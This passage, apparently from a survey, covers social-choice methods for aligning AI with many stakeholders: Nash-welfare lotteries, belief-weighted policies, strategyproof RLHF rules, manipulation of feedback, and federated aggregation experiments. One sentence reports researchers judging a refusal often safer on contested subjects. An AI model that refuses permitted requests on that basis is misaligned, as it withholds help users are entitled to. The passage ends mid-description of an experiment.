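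A lottery p* that maximises Nash welfare is always in the core, as long as utilities are not negative and everyone can get something. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, so shifting a little probability from p* towards any other lottery p′ cannot raise that sum. Taking the derivative gives

Σᵢ Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p*) ≤ n.

If a coalition S could block p*, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be larger. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is a contradiction.

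As with Nash welfare, the guarantee depends on the zero point. If we add 20 to everyone's returns, Chloe's third is worth 9.3 while A gives her 20, so she can no longer block A. People may also care about more than their returns. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a version of the core in terms of each person's share of the decisions, and gives an example in which one person can block the Nash lottery.

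### Consensus statements, token by token

Blair and Larson apply the core to written statements. They represent each person by a language model that is prompted with the person's written opinion and assigns a probability to every next token. They multiply the probabilities of a statement's tokens to get the probability that the model would write that statement. They use this as the person's utility for the statement, and unlike a learned reward, it has a natural zero.

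Their algorithm finds the lottery over complete statements with the highest Nash welfare, then converts it into a policy that writes statements token by token. The policy picks each token with its probability under the lottery, given the text so far. Finished statements therefore have exactly the same probabilities as in the lottery, so the policy is in the core.

To test this, they generated artificial people and gradually made their preferences more polarised. At each level, they calculated the largest factor by which any coalition, using only its proportional share, could multiply every member's utility. A factor above 1 means the coalition can block the policy. For the Nash policy, the factor stayed at 1 throughout. As polarisation increased, choosing tokens uniformly became steadily easier to block, and the statement with the highest total utility became very easy to block. This confirms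 the theorem on a very small example, but it doesn't show that real groups would accept the result.

For longer texts, the algorithm can choose blocks of several tokens at a time. The policy is then in the core only relative to the statements those blocks can form. Blair and Larson prove that the loss of Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, because the blocks may exclude the statements everyone likes.

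When a group needs a single statement, they maximise the lowest utility of any member instead. They measure success by the statement's perplexity for the person it suits least, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token under that person's model. Across three topics, it averaged 2.9 for beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial drafts at each step, and 6.4 for the best of four ordinary drafts. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements and revises them in response to criticism, averaged 15.7, or 9.7 when run with the same language model as the other methods.

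Beam search optimised the same measure used to score it, so it is unsurprising that it scored best. The measure is also only loosely related to what people think. In data from 42 people who had rated statements about abortion, a statement's probability under a person's model predicted that person's ratings better when the model was given more of the text of their opinion. Even with the full text, the correlation was fairly low. Blair and Larson recommend treating the statements as material for further discussion, not as decisions.

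### What the user sees

On the earlier political question, six of ten annotators rank the answers X-Y-Z and four rank them Y-Z-X. A system with one reward function for each group could reply in several ways.

It could give everyone the compromise, Y. This is predictable, but most people never get the answer they want.

The system could draw a viewpoint at random, giving X 60% of the time and Y 40%. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues recommend this for creative work, where a model that keeps repeating its highest-scoring answer is a problem. If the viewpoints match real annotators, this is close to random dictatorship and reduces total welfare by a similar amount.

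The system could also show X and Y together, which suits advice and brainstorming. However, it then has to generate an answer from every viewpoint, and the user has more to read. This approach also works only for text, since an assistant that books a flight has to pick one option.

A fourth possibility is to let each user choose a viewpoint. This avoids compromising between viewpoints or picking one at random, but it can create echo chambers. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues see this risk as a reason to offer a few viewpoints instead of a model for every person.

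The main objection to random draws is inconsistency. A user who asks the same question twice may get contradictory answers, and drawing a new viewpoint for each of several linked questions could produce a combination that no one believes. Drawing once per conversation largely solves this, because each reward function ranks responses consistently. But fairness then holds only across many conversations, and a user may spend a whole conversation with a viewpoint they dislike. For highly contested subjects, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer, though they warn that the framing of a seemingly neutral answer can still favour one side.

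## Stakeholders who disagree about the facts

The methods so far assume that everyone agrees on how likely each action is to lead to each result, but people often disagree about this too. Two residents may both want fewer accidents, yet disagree about a lower speed limit because only one expects it to work. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what a Pareto optimal policy looks like when stakeholders hold different beliefs, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develops the result further.

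### The cake bet

Alice and Bob share a robot that is about to receive a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it decides.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob get 20 each. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both therefore prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

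A robot that uses fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20, whatever the colour. Bob therefore gets the whole cake if r is below 1/3, Alice gets it if r is above 2/3, and the robot splits it if r is in between.

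If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, an even split scores the same as giving Bob everything, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Alice would then never get more than half, which is worth 20 to her, less than the 27 she expects from the bet. Likewise, if her weight is 2/3, Bob would never get more than half. Every fixed weighting is therefore worse than the bet for at least one of them.

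Fixed weights work if the designer applies them only once, to the value each person expects from a complete policy before anyone sees the cake. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and always splitting scores 20. The problem comes from applying the same weights again after the robot has seen the colour. Nothing is uncertain by then, and giving each person half the cake is worth more in total than giving one person all of it, so the robot splits it.

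### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch's theorem gives the general rule. At any step, let o be the observations the system has made so far and a the actions it has taken. Let Pⱼ(o | a) be the probability that stakeholder j's original beliefs gave to those observations, assuming those actions. A Pareto optimal policy for two stakeholders always chooses the next action to maximise

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂],

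where w₁ and w₂ are fixed starting weights and Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is the utility that stakeholder j would now expect from the action. Conversely, any policy that follows this rule with positive starting weights is Pareto optimal. The same result holds for more than two stakeholders.

Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, the rule evaluates each person's utility using that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by how well those beliefs predicted the system's observations. If everyone has the same beliefs, the ratios between the weights stay constant and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

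With equal starting weights, if the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and giving Alice everything would score 18, less than splitting, so the robot would split the cake. When two people start with equal weights and are equally sure of opposite outcomes, the bet is worthwhile only if each is more than two-thirds sure.

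In the proof, randomising between policies again makes the set of achievable expected utilities convex, even though each person calculates them from their own beliefs. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

Suppose a single decision problem begins with a hidden coin toss. With probability w₁, the world behaves as the first person believes and the system's payoff is U₁. With probability w₂, it behaves as the second person believes and the payoff is U₂. A policy's expected payoff is the same weighted sum, so solving the problem also maximises that sum. The best action at each step depends on how likely each side of the coin is, given what the system has seen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of side j is proportional to wⱼPⱼ(o | a), which is the shifting weight in the theorem.

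The coin exists only in the proof, so a red cake isn't evidence that Alice's interests matter more than Bob's, even though the robot acts as if it were. Critch speculates that a person who weighed several outlooks in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

### What happens to the loser

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule on a small grid representing a frozen lake. One stakeholder wanted the system to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time.

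In a world where moves never failed, the system first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the first stakeholder's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes the weight was about six times its starting value, and the system turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first stakeholder had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and no later observation could raise it.

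Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing stakeholder would still expect at each point, given that stakeholder's own beliefs. The estimate fell sharply when the system turned away from goal 2, and immediately after the failed move in the slippery world. They acknowledge that losers may be tempted to end the cooperation when this happens. The theorem assumes that they can't, which is a strong assumption if the stakeholders are two governments.

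The rule can therefore appeal to both sides beforehand but leave one of them with nothing afterwards. It doesn't guarantee that both will find the deal attractive beforehand, because a policy that serves only Alice can also be Pareto optimal. The theorem doesn't specify the starting weights. Critch notes that stakeholders would have to bargain over them, and that each would need to expect at least as much as they could get without an agreement. A reviewer of the 2018 paper for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality at all, since they often prefer a fairer policy.

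The theorem also assumes that the stakeholders know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Critch calls this assumption critical. If Alice learned that Bob had already seen the baker's order, she should change her mind about the colour instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that a stakeholder might give up some weight in exchange for such information. Few people could state a probability for everything a system might observe, and those who could might gain by misstating their beliefs.

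### Spurious unanimity

A more basic objection is that the bet may not be a good idea even though both sides want it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear, and expect the bridge to bring in many foreign products and techniques. The others want to preserve the old way of life, and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone supports the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do.

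Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives society no reason to build the bridge. The cake bet has the same structure. Alice and Bob want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs, so both favour the bet.

Stakeholders can also agree on an aggregation rule because they hold conflicting beliefs about the facts. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of two camps that disagree about a proposed amendment. Both support requiring a two-thirds majority, because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

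Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, not fighting 0 and dying −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer the duel. But the two men's utilities add up to −4 whoever wins.

The researchers therefore require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. They prove that society's beliefs must then be a weighted average of individual beliefs, and its utility function a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem allows negative weights, but further conditions can rule them out. With equal weights, the robot would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and always split it. It would split the cake whatever probability it used, because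 the two people's utilities add up to 40 if it does and only 30 if it settles the bet.

Some restriction of this kind is hard to avoid. Mongin explains that, under mild technical conditions, if a society has a single belief and a single utility function and follows every unanimous strict preference, it must copy either its beliefs or its utilities from one person. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar conflict even when society can take people's different beliefs into account more flexibly.

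Critch and Russell still require the system to respect every unanimous preference, but they don't require it to maximise a single utility function. In their example, a robot weights Alice's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's if a cake is red and one ninth as heavily if it is green, although neither of them cares about the colour.

### When averaging beliefs goes wrong

Averaging beliefs has its own problems. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, say 5%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone then asks them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls, counting zero as even. Suppose both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each puts the chance at 5%, and the average is also 5%. But an observer who knows how the draws worked can infer from these answers that both balls were white, so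 the number was certainly even.

If the two people heard each other's answers, they would work this out and agree. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related criticism of the restricted unanimity condition, which can require society to act against what everyone would prefer after pooling their information. Stakeholders should therefore share what they know before anyone averages their beliefs or settles a bet between them.

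People who share beliefs may still reach a spurious agreement if they are unsure of the probabilities. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians consider the same set of probabilities, but their agreement is spurious because they differ in both tastes and beliefs. The paper proposes a weaker condition, under which society follows unanimous preferences when people have the same tastes.

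### A test for bets

A designer might want to allow useful agreements between people with different beliefs while excluding pure bets. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test for this in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. Everyone a change affects must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared that belief.

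For example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of making $10 million, but she doesn't want to risk $1 million of her own money. Barry puts the chance at only 30%, but will provide the money in return for half the profit. Even at 30%, he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million, and Agnes gains because she no longer risks her own money. The deal passes because it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

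No single belief about the cake's colour makes the bet better than splitting for both Alice and Bob. If p is the chance that the cake is red, Alice does better than the 20 she gets from splitting only if 30p > 20, so p must be above 2/3. Bob does better only if p is below 1/3.

The second part of the test is easier to apply because it requires only people's utilities, not their beliefs. But nobody has to hold the shared belief or even find it plausible. Gilboa and colleagues (2013) point out that any bet would pass if one added a far-fetched possibility in which the change brings everyone eternal bliss. Allowing only mixtures of people's actual beliefs avoids this, but the designer then needs to know those beliefs, and everyone may be wrong in the same direction.

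### Should a system settle bets?

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks why society should stop two investors from betting if both know they simply disagree and nobody else is harmed. He also doubts that regulators could reliably distinguish bets from trades people make for other reasons, such as reducing risk.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* argues that restrictions on trades based on differing beliefs are hard to apply consistently. It sets three conditions for a regulator. The regulator must allow trades between people with identical beliefs, must allow any combination of unrelated trades of this kind, and, if it allows two unrelated trades together, must also allow each one separately. Only a policy of allowing everything meets all three conditions, so anyone who wants to restrict bets has to reject at least one.

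Critch and Russell also give a practical reason for settling bets. If two nations can't agree on terms for sharing a powerful AI system, they may build separate ones and race each other, leaving less time to make either safe. They are more likely to share if both expect to benefit from the system's policy. This is a good argument when the parties understand the bet, can refuse it and will keep to it if they lose.

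It is much weaker for a chatbot's users or a city's residents, who never agreed to bet their influence on their predictions. Under Critch's rule, people who had been misinformed about the effects of a policy would also lose influence over its goals. For systems like these, it seems better to use the best available evidence to predict what each policy will do, and to aggregate people's values separately. Economists of the ex post school take a similar approach, but Mongin points out that they don't say how society should arrive at its probabilities. Somebody would still have to decide whose forecasts the system uses.

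## Misreported preferences and rules that resist them

Under most of the rules so far, people's reports are accepted unchecked, which gives people a reason to lie. In the example, if the system maximises the sum of reported returns, A wins with 18 and Chloe gets nothing. If she doubles her numbers, C wins with 24 and her true return is 8. Any exaggeration above 25% is enough. Nobody can catch her, because her choices don't reveal the scale of her returns. If Ana and Ben exaggerate too, the outcome depends on who exaggerates most.

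Rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 prevents this lie but not others. On that scale, B is worth 0.375 to Chloe, and A beats B with a total of 2 to 1.625. If she claims that B is worth 0.8, B wins with 2.05 and she gets a return of 3 instead of 0.

Annotators can also manipulate rankings. In the earlier political example, six of ten annotators rank the answers X-Y-Z and four rank them Y-Z-X, so pooled training gives Y the highest reward. If three of the six pretend to rank Y last, Y's win rate falls from 70% to 55%, and X comes first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues noted this incentive in RLHF, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats collecting feedback as an incentive-design problem.

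### Gibbard's theorems

A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few voting rules are strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, when people may hold any ranking. Every such rule can be manipulated unless at most two options can ever win or the rule has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible winners.

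Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) extended the analysis to lotteries. People rank a finite number of options without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability. A rule is strategyproof if no one can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities fit their true ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule amounts to a random choice among simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ballot or chooses only between two fixed options.

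One example is random dictatorship, which draws a ballot at random and picks its first choice. If Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's ballots are equally likely to be drawn, it plays A two thirds of the time and C one third, for an expected total return of 17.3. Chloe's expected return is 2.7. Another example draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. This plays A two thirds of the time and B one third, which raises the expected total to 17.7 but lowers Chloe's expected return to 1.

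The random-pair rule can fail badly, because an option that everyone ranks first still loses whenever it isn't drawn. With three or more options, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that never choose an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. If we also require that no other lottery would be better for everyone, only ordinary dictatorship is left.

Letting people report how strongly they feel doesn't widen the choice of strategyproof rules. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give a new proof of a theorem by Aanund Hylland, who never published his own. The theorem assumes that people report utilities from 0 to 1 for at least three options, and that the rule must pick any option that is everyone's favourite. The only strategyproof rules are again random dictatorships, which use only each person's favourite. Other strategyproof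 rules are possible if people can't perceive differences in utility below some minimum size, but these rules approach random dictatorship as that minimum shrinks.

Dutta and colleagues also show that random dictatorship can miss an option that every voter likes. Suppose 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. Random dictatorship never picks the second choice. If each voter values their favourite at 1, the second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0, random dictatorship produces a total value of 1, while the second choice would produce 900.

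### When people live with their own demonstrations

These theorems assume that people care only about the outcome and lose nothing by the false report itself. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting where people have to give up some of their own reward to misrepresent what they want. Several people first do some work themselves and earn rewards from it. A robot watches, infers what they want, and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards.

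Manipulation would be easy if demonstrations had no consequences for the people giving them. A common way to learn from demonstrations is to make the robot's behaviour match their average. Suppose two people spend 20% and 30% of their time on a task, and a third wants the robot to spend 50% on it. If the third person spends all their time on the task, the average is exactly 50%. Fickinger and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such demonstrations, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent manipulation. However, lying doesn't always help. In a small simulation in an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) found that whether one person's best demonstration was honest depended on their partner's tastes.

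When people earn rewards from their own work, person i wants to maximise

β · Rᵢ(own demonstration) + expected Rᵢ(robot's behaviour),

where β is the importance of the demonstration relative to what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, nobody gains by working below their best when β > M. A worse demonstration costs at least one unit of reward, which counts β times, and the robot can give back at most M. For rewards that aren't whole numbers, the condition is β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. (The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step, but the argument needs it to be the largest total reward from the robot's behaviour.)

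For Ana, Ben and Chloe, M is 10 and the smallest gap is Ben's, between 8 and 7, so β must be above 10, meaning their own work has to matter more than ten times as much as the robot's. This condition is far from met when a robot learns from a day of demonstrations and then works for years.

Even a smaller loss from misreporting reduces the incentive to do it. With three voters, three options and plurality voting, a third of possible utility functions give a voter a reason to vote strategically when β = 0, but a ninth do when β = 1. Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting racist comments within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive posts.

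Even honest demonstrations may reveal only what each person likes best, which isn't enough to find a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people collect a reward only for actions they haven't chosen before. People who prefer to get rewards sooner will then choose actions in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking.

### Menus and votes on each query

Another way to get around the theorems is to restrict the preferences that people are assumed to have. As in their analysis of welfare floors, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features.

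A rule is strategyproof exactly when it offers each person a menu of possible policies that depends only on other people's reports, and then gives that person their favourite from the menu. Under random dictatorship, every policy on Chloe's menu picks A two thirds of the time and an option of her choice the other third. She likes C best, so an honest report gets her the best policy on the menu. Maximising the sum of reported returns is not strategyproof, because Chloe can obtain A, B or C by choosing which numbers to report, but honest numbers give her A, the option she likes least.

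Nobody has a full list of the rules that pass, so Wojtowicz and colleagues describe one large family. Each query has two possible responses, and each person's reported preferences count as a vote for one of them. The rule turns the votes into a probability for each response. It can follow the majority, set each response's probability to its share of the votes, or require a two-thirds majority, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely.

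All these rules are strategyproof. A person's welfare is an average over queries, and a false vote can only make their preferred response to a query less likely. Exaggeration has no effect, because the rules use only the direction of each preference.

Gibbard's random-pair rule belongs to this family if each pair of options is treated as a query. The rule seemed poor because it threw away good options for no reason, but here the situation determines which two options are available. The main limitation of the result is that it relies on each query having only two options. A chatbot can usually write far more than two responses to a prompt, and if people can have any preferences among three or more of them, Gibbard's theorem applies again.

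### Random dictatorship in a single model

Random dictatorship is the member of this family that matches the share of votes and uses the same weights on every query. The designer must set these weights before seeing any reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can implement it, without training a model for each person and choosing among them by lottery. The average of everyone's ideal impacts is itself a possible impact, and a single setting of the model's parameters can produce it, or come arbitrarily close if it lies on the edge of the possible range. The model randomizes its responses so that each person's average welfare is the same as under the lottery.

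In the four datasets discussed earlier, random dictatorship lost between 16% and 42% of the best total welfare. In the worst case, the loss has no limit. Suppose a chatbot faces two equally common queries, one about whether to add detail and one about whether to add warnings.

| | Gain from detail | Gain from warnings |
|---|---|---|
| First user | 11 | 9 |
| Second user | −9 | −11 |
| Total | 2 | −2 |

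The best policy adds the detail and leaves out the warnings. Neither user would choose it as dictator, because the first would add both and the second would add neither. With equal weights, random dictatorship has the same total welfare as tossing a coin, which is zero on the scale Wojtowicz and colleagues use. The best policy has a positive total, so the ratio of its welfare to that of random dictatorship is infinite. The users' strong preferences cancel out in the sum, leaving a small shared interest, but each dictator acts on their own strong preferences.

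Random dictatorship can also do worse than a coin toss. In the earlier college example, showing students information about the Pell Grant raises average utility by 3.2, but only 20% of users want it. Random dictatorship therefore shows it 20% of the time, which gives 0.96 less average utility than tossing a coin. Always showing it gives 1.6 more than tossing a coin.

The "unbounded" result depends on this choice of zero. If we set each person's utility to zero at their worst possible outcome, random dictatorship with equal weights achieves at least 1/n of the best possible total utility for n people, because each person has a 1/n chance of getting their favourite policy.

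### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

As described earlier, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on welfare as answering each query as a randomly drawn annotator would. It is a random dictatorship, and therefore one of these strategyproof rules, if annotators always choose the response they prefer, the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, and each annotator has the same weight on every query. The first two conditions make RLHF match the share of votes on each query.

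Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, which lets them manipulate the result. Suppose someone slightly prefers detailed answers and would honestly choose them 75% of the time. By choosing them every time, they make the trained model more likely to give detailed answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that reporting stronger preferences in the same direction always helps, so there is no best report. If everyone does this, the result approaches the strategyproof limit. However, the data then contain no information about how strongly people feel, and the earlier guarantees on average utility relied on that information.

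The result also assumes that the model samples responses with the probabilities fitted during training. A model that always gives the highest-reward response follows the Borda count, so the three annotators at the start of this section could gain by pretending to rank Y last.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also call these rules "unanimous", but in the weak sense that if all stakeholders have identical preferences, the system does what is best by those preferences. This doesn't guarantee that the system respects every comparison on which people with different preferences agree, and pooled training can fail to do so, as described earlier.

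### Taking the median of separate models

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) look for a rule that limits lying when developers must estimate preferences from noisy comparisons. They first show that existing methods that estimate each person's reward separately can be manipulated.

Suppose one labeller values only detail and another values only clarity. Response a has half a unit of each, and response b has three quarters of a unit of detail and no clarity. The sum of utilities is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins. If the first labeller claims to dislike clarity as much as they like detail, the sum falls to 0.5 for a and stays at 0.75 for b, so b wins and the first labeller's actual utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

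Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single labeller can make the policy chosen by Zhong and colleagues' method almost worthless by claiming to care about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. But methods that fully prevent such manipulation can also perform badly. Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average welfare for k labellers, even with unlimited data.

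They therefore add an assumption, that a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeller's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set around each labeller's weights.
3. Take the median weight on each feature across labellers, for every combination of weights in the confidence sets.
4. Score each policy by the lowest welfare that any of these medians gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

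Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three labellers' weights on detail are −1, 2 and 5, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third labeller reports 500. With exact estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature, because it increases the feature as far as possible when its median weight is positive and reduces it as far as possible when the median is negative.

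Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. With probability 1 − δ, labeller i's gain from lying is at most a constant times

κᵢ√((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. κᵢ is smaller when labeller i's comparisons provide good information about every policy the system might adopt. Good information about the best policy alone isn't enough, because a lie could lead the system to a different one.

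If everyone is honest, the average welfare lost is at most a constant times

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + κ*k√((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ* depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labellers. Doubling that number therefore requires about four times as many comparisons from each person to keep the second term the same.

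The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average as more people take part. That assumption is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in the college example, where the grant information benefits users on average but harms the median user. Adding more users like these wouldn't shrink the term. The assumption of independent features is also strong for text, since adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer. The method is most suitable when developers can adjust features separately and no minority cares far more than everyone else.

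### Changing who counts and what people want

A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to lie on a ballot, but people can influence the result in other ways. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, groups them by the three choices that any social choice system requires: who counts, how to measure what they want, and how to combine the results.

Changing who counts can have the same effect as lying. If Chloe registers twice, the sum of returns is 24 for C and 18 for A, as if she had doubled her numbers. Excluding Ben also makes C win, by 12 to 10. Random dictatorship doesn't prevent such changes from affecting the outcome, since registering Chloe twice raises the probability of C from a third to a half. Baum points out that if AI systems ever count as stakeholders, someone could create large numbers of votes by copying software.

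Baum's other examples include voter suppression and, at the extreme, killing people with opposing values. A system that follows the values of everyone now alive also reflects the effects of past violence. Without genocide, Indigenous peoples would probably be a much larger share of the population of the Americas, so their values would have more weight.

Designers can bias the measurement of what people want by asking loaded survey questions. Propaganda and forced assimilation can change what people want. So can education and honest argument, which Baum also counts as "manipulation". He suggests judging each case by whether existing collective decisions support it, whether it improves the choice of who counts and how, or whether it is good under an independent ethical theory. By the second standard, the campaign for women's suffrage was a good manipulation. Designers can't leave these judgements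 to the aggregated values of society, because the judgements help to determine what those values are.

Baum warns that designers could look through the ethically defensible rules and pick whichever gives the result they want. With Ana, Ben and Chloe's original returns, a designer who wants A can maximise the sum, one who wants B can maximise the product, and one who wants C can maximise the minimum. Each could give a respectable argument for the choice, and honest reporting by all three stakeholders would not prevent this.

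## Experiments that change only the aggregation rule

Aggregation rules can disagree badly on examples designed to make them disagree. To measure how much they differ in practice, researchers need to change only the rule and keep the people, data and system the same. They also need a score that doesn't favour one of the rules. In the warehouse experiment, for instance, the welfare functions were given deliberately mismatched scales and then did worse on a score that used a common scale.

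### Combining countries' rewards

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained the small language model Gemma-2B-it on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys. The model predicts how a typical group would answer. The prompt doesn't name a country, so the model has to make one prediction for all countries.

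The training is federated, so each country keeps its own data and sends the server only scores. A small model for each country predicts how people there would answer and scores the language model's output against that prediction. The server combines the scores into one reward by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries whose scores have been low so far.

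In one version of the task, the model ranks the possible answers and earns points for each answer it puts in the right place, with more points for the top places. These are the results when the same points serve as the reward and as the final score:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | **0.47** |
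| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | **0.95** | **0.61** | 0.45 |

Training on the minimum score left the lowest-scoring country with a lower score than any of the other three rules did. This is likely because the server takes the minimum separately for each question. The lowest-scoring country can change between questions, so raising these minimums isn't the same as helping the country that does worst overall. The order of the rules also depends on the reward. With Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, as the reward, the lowest-scoring country got 0.44 points under the maximum rule and 0.40 under the average rule.

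The adaptive rule has the best average score in Srewa and colleagues' experiment, though the paper reports no error bars for the differences between rules. They also conclude that it best protects the worst-served group, but their discussion gives its lowest score as 0.61, which their table lists as its average.

The fairness index can also mislead, because it measures how equal the countries' scores are, not how high. For each question, it is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean. Two countries with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 have an index of 0.96, while two countries with 0.2 each have an index of 1. The index is even more misleading for distances, where a higher number is worse. In the version of the task where the model predicts percentages, training on the ranking points left the model's KL divergence from the countries' answers at about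 0.5, roughly twice what it was after training on a distance between distributions. Yet the fairness index for KL divergence was higher after training on the ranking points, at 0.96 to 0.98 compared with 0.90 to 0.94.

That distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper prints it as a reward without reversing its sign, so a system that maximised it as written would learn to predict badly. But training cut the average distance from 0.10 to between 0.03 and 0.05, so the software presumably reversed the sign somewhere. The paper doesn't specify where, which affects what the rules mean, because the smallest value belongs to the best-served country before the reversal and to the worst-served country after it.

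In this case the confusion hardly changes the results. The average, minimum and adaptive rules each gave an average distance of 0.05 and a worst-country distance of 0.06. The maximum rule gave 0.03 and 0.07. With so little difference between countries, a rule can do little to improve one country's result at another's expense, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys may be unusually easy to reconcile.

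The adaptive rule also uses the plain average when scores are similar, which it defines as an index of at least 0.9. With two countries, the index falls below 0.9 only if one scores more than twice as much as the other. When the researchers trained on cosine similarity, another measure of how well predictions match, the index for that measure was about 0.99. The adaptive and average rules then had the same results in almost every column, probably because the adaptive rule was using the plain average.

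### Changing how much each rater counts

A developer can also keep the training method and change only how much weight it gives each person who supplies comparisons. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, did this with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language model responses. Their full dataset has 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, who are not representative of any country. The researchers used sortition, the random selection with quotas that organisers use for citizens' assemblies, to match the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion.

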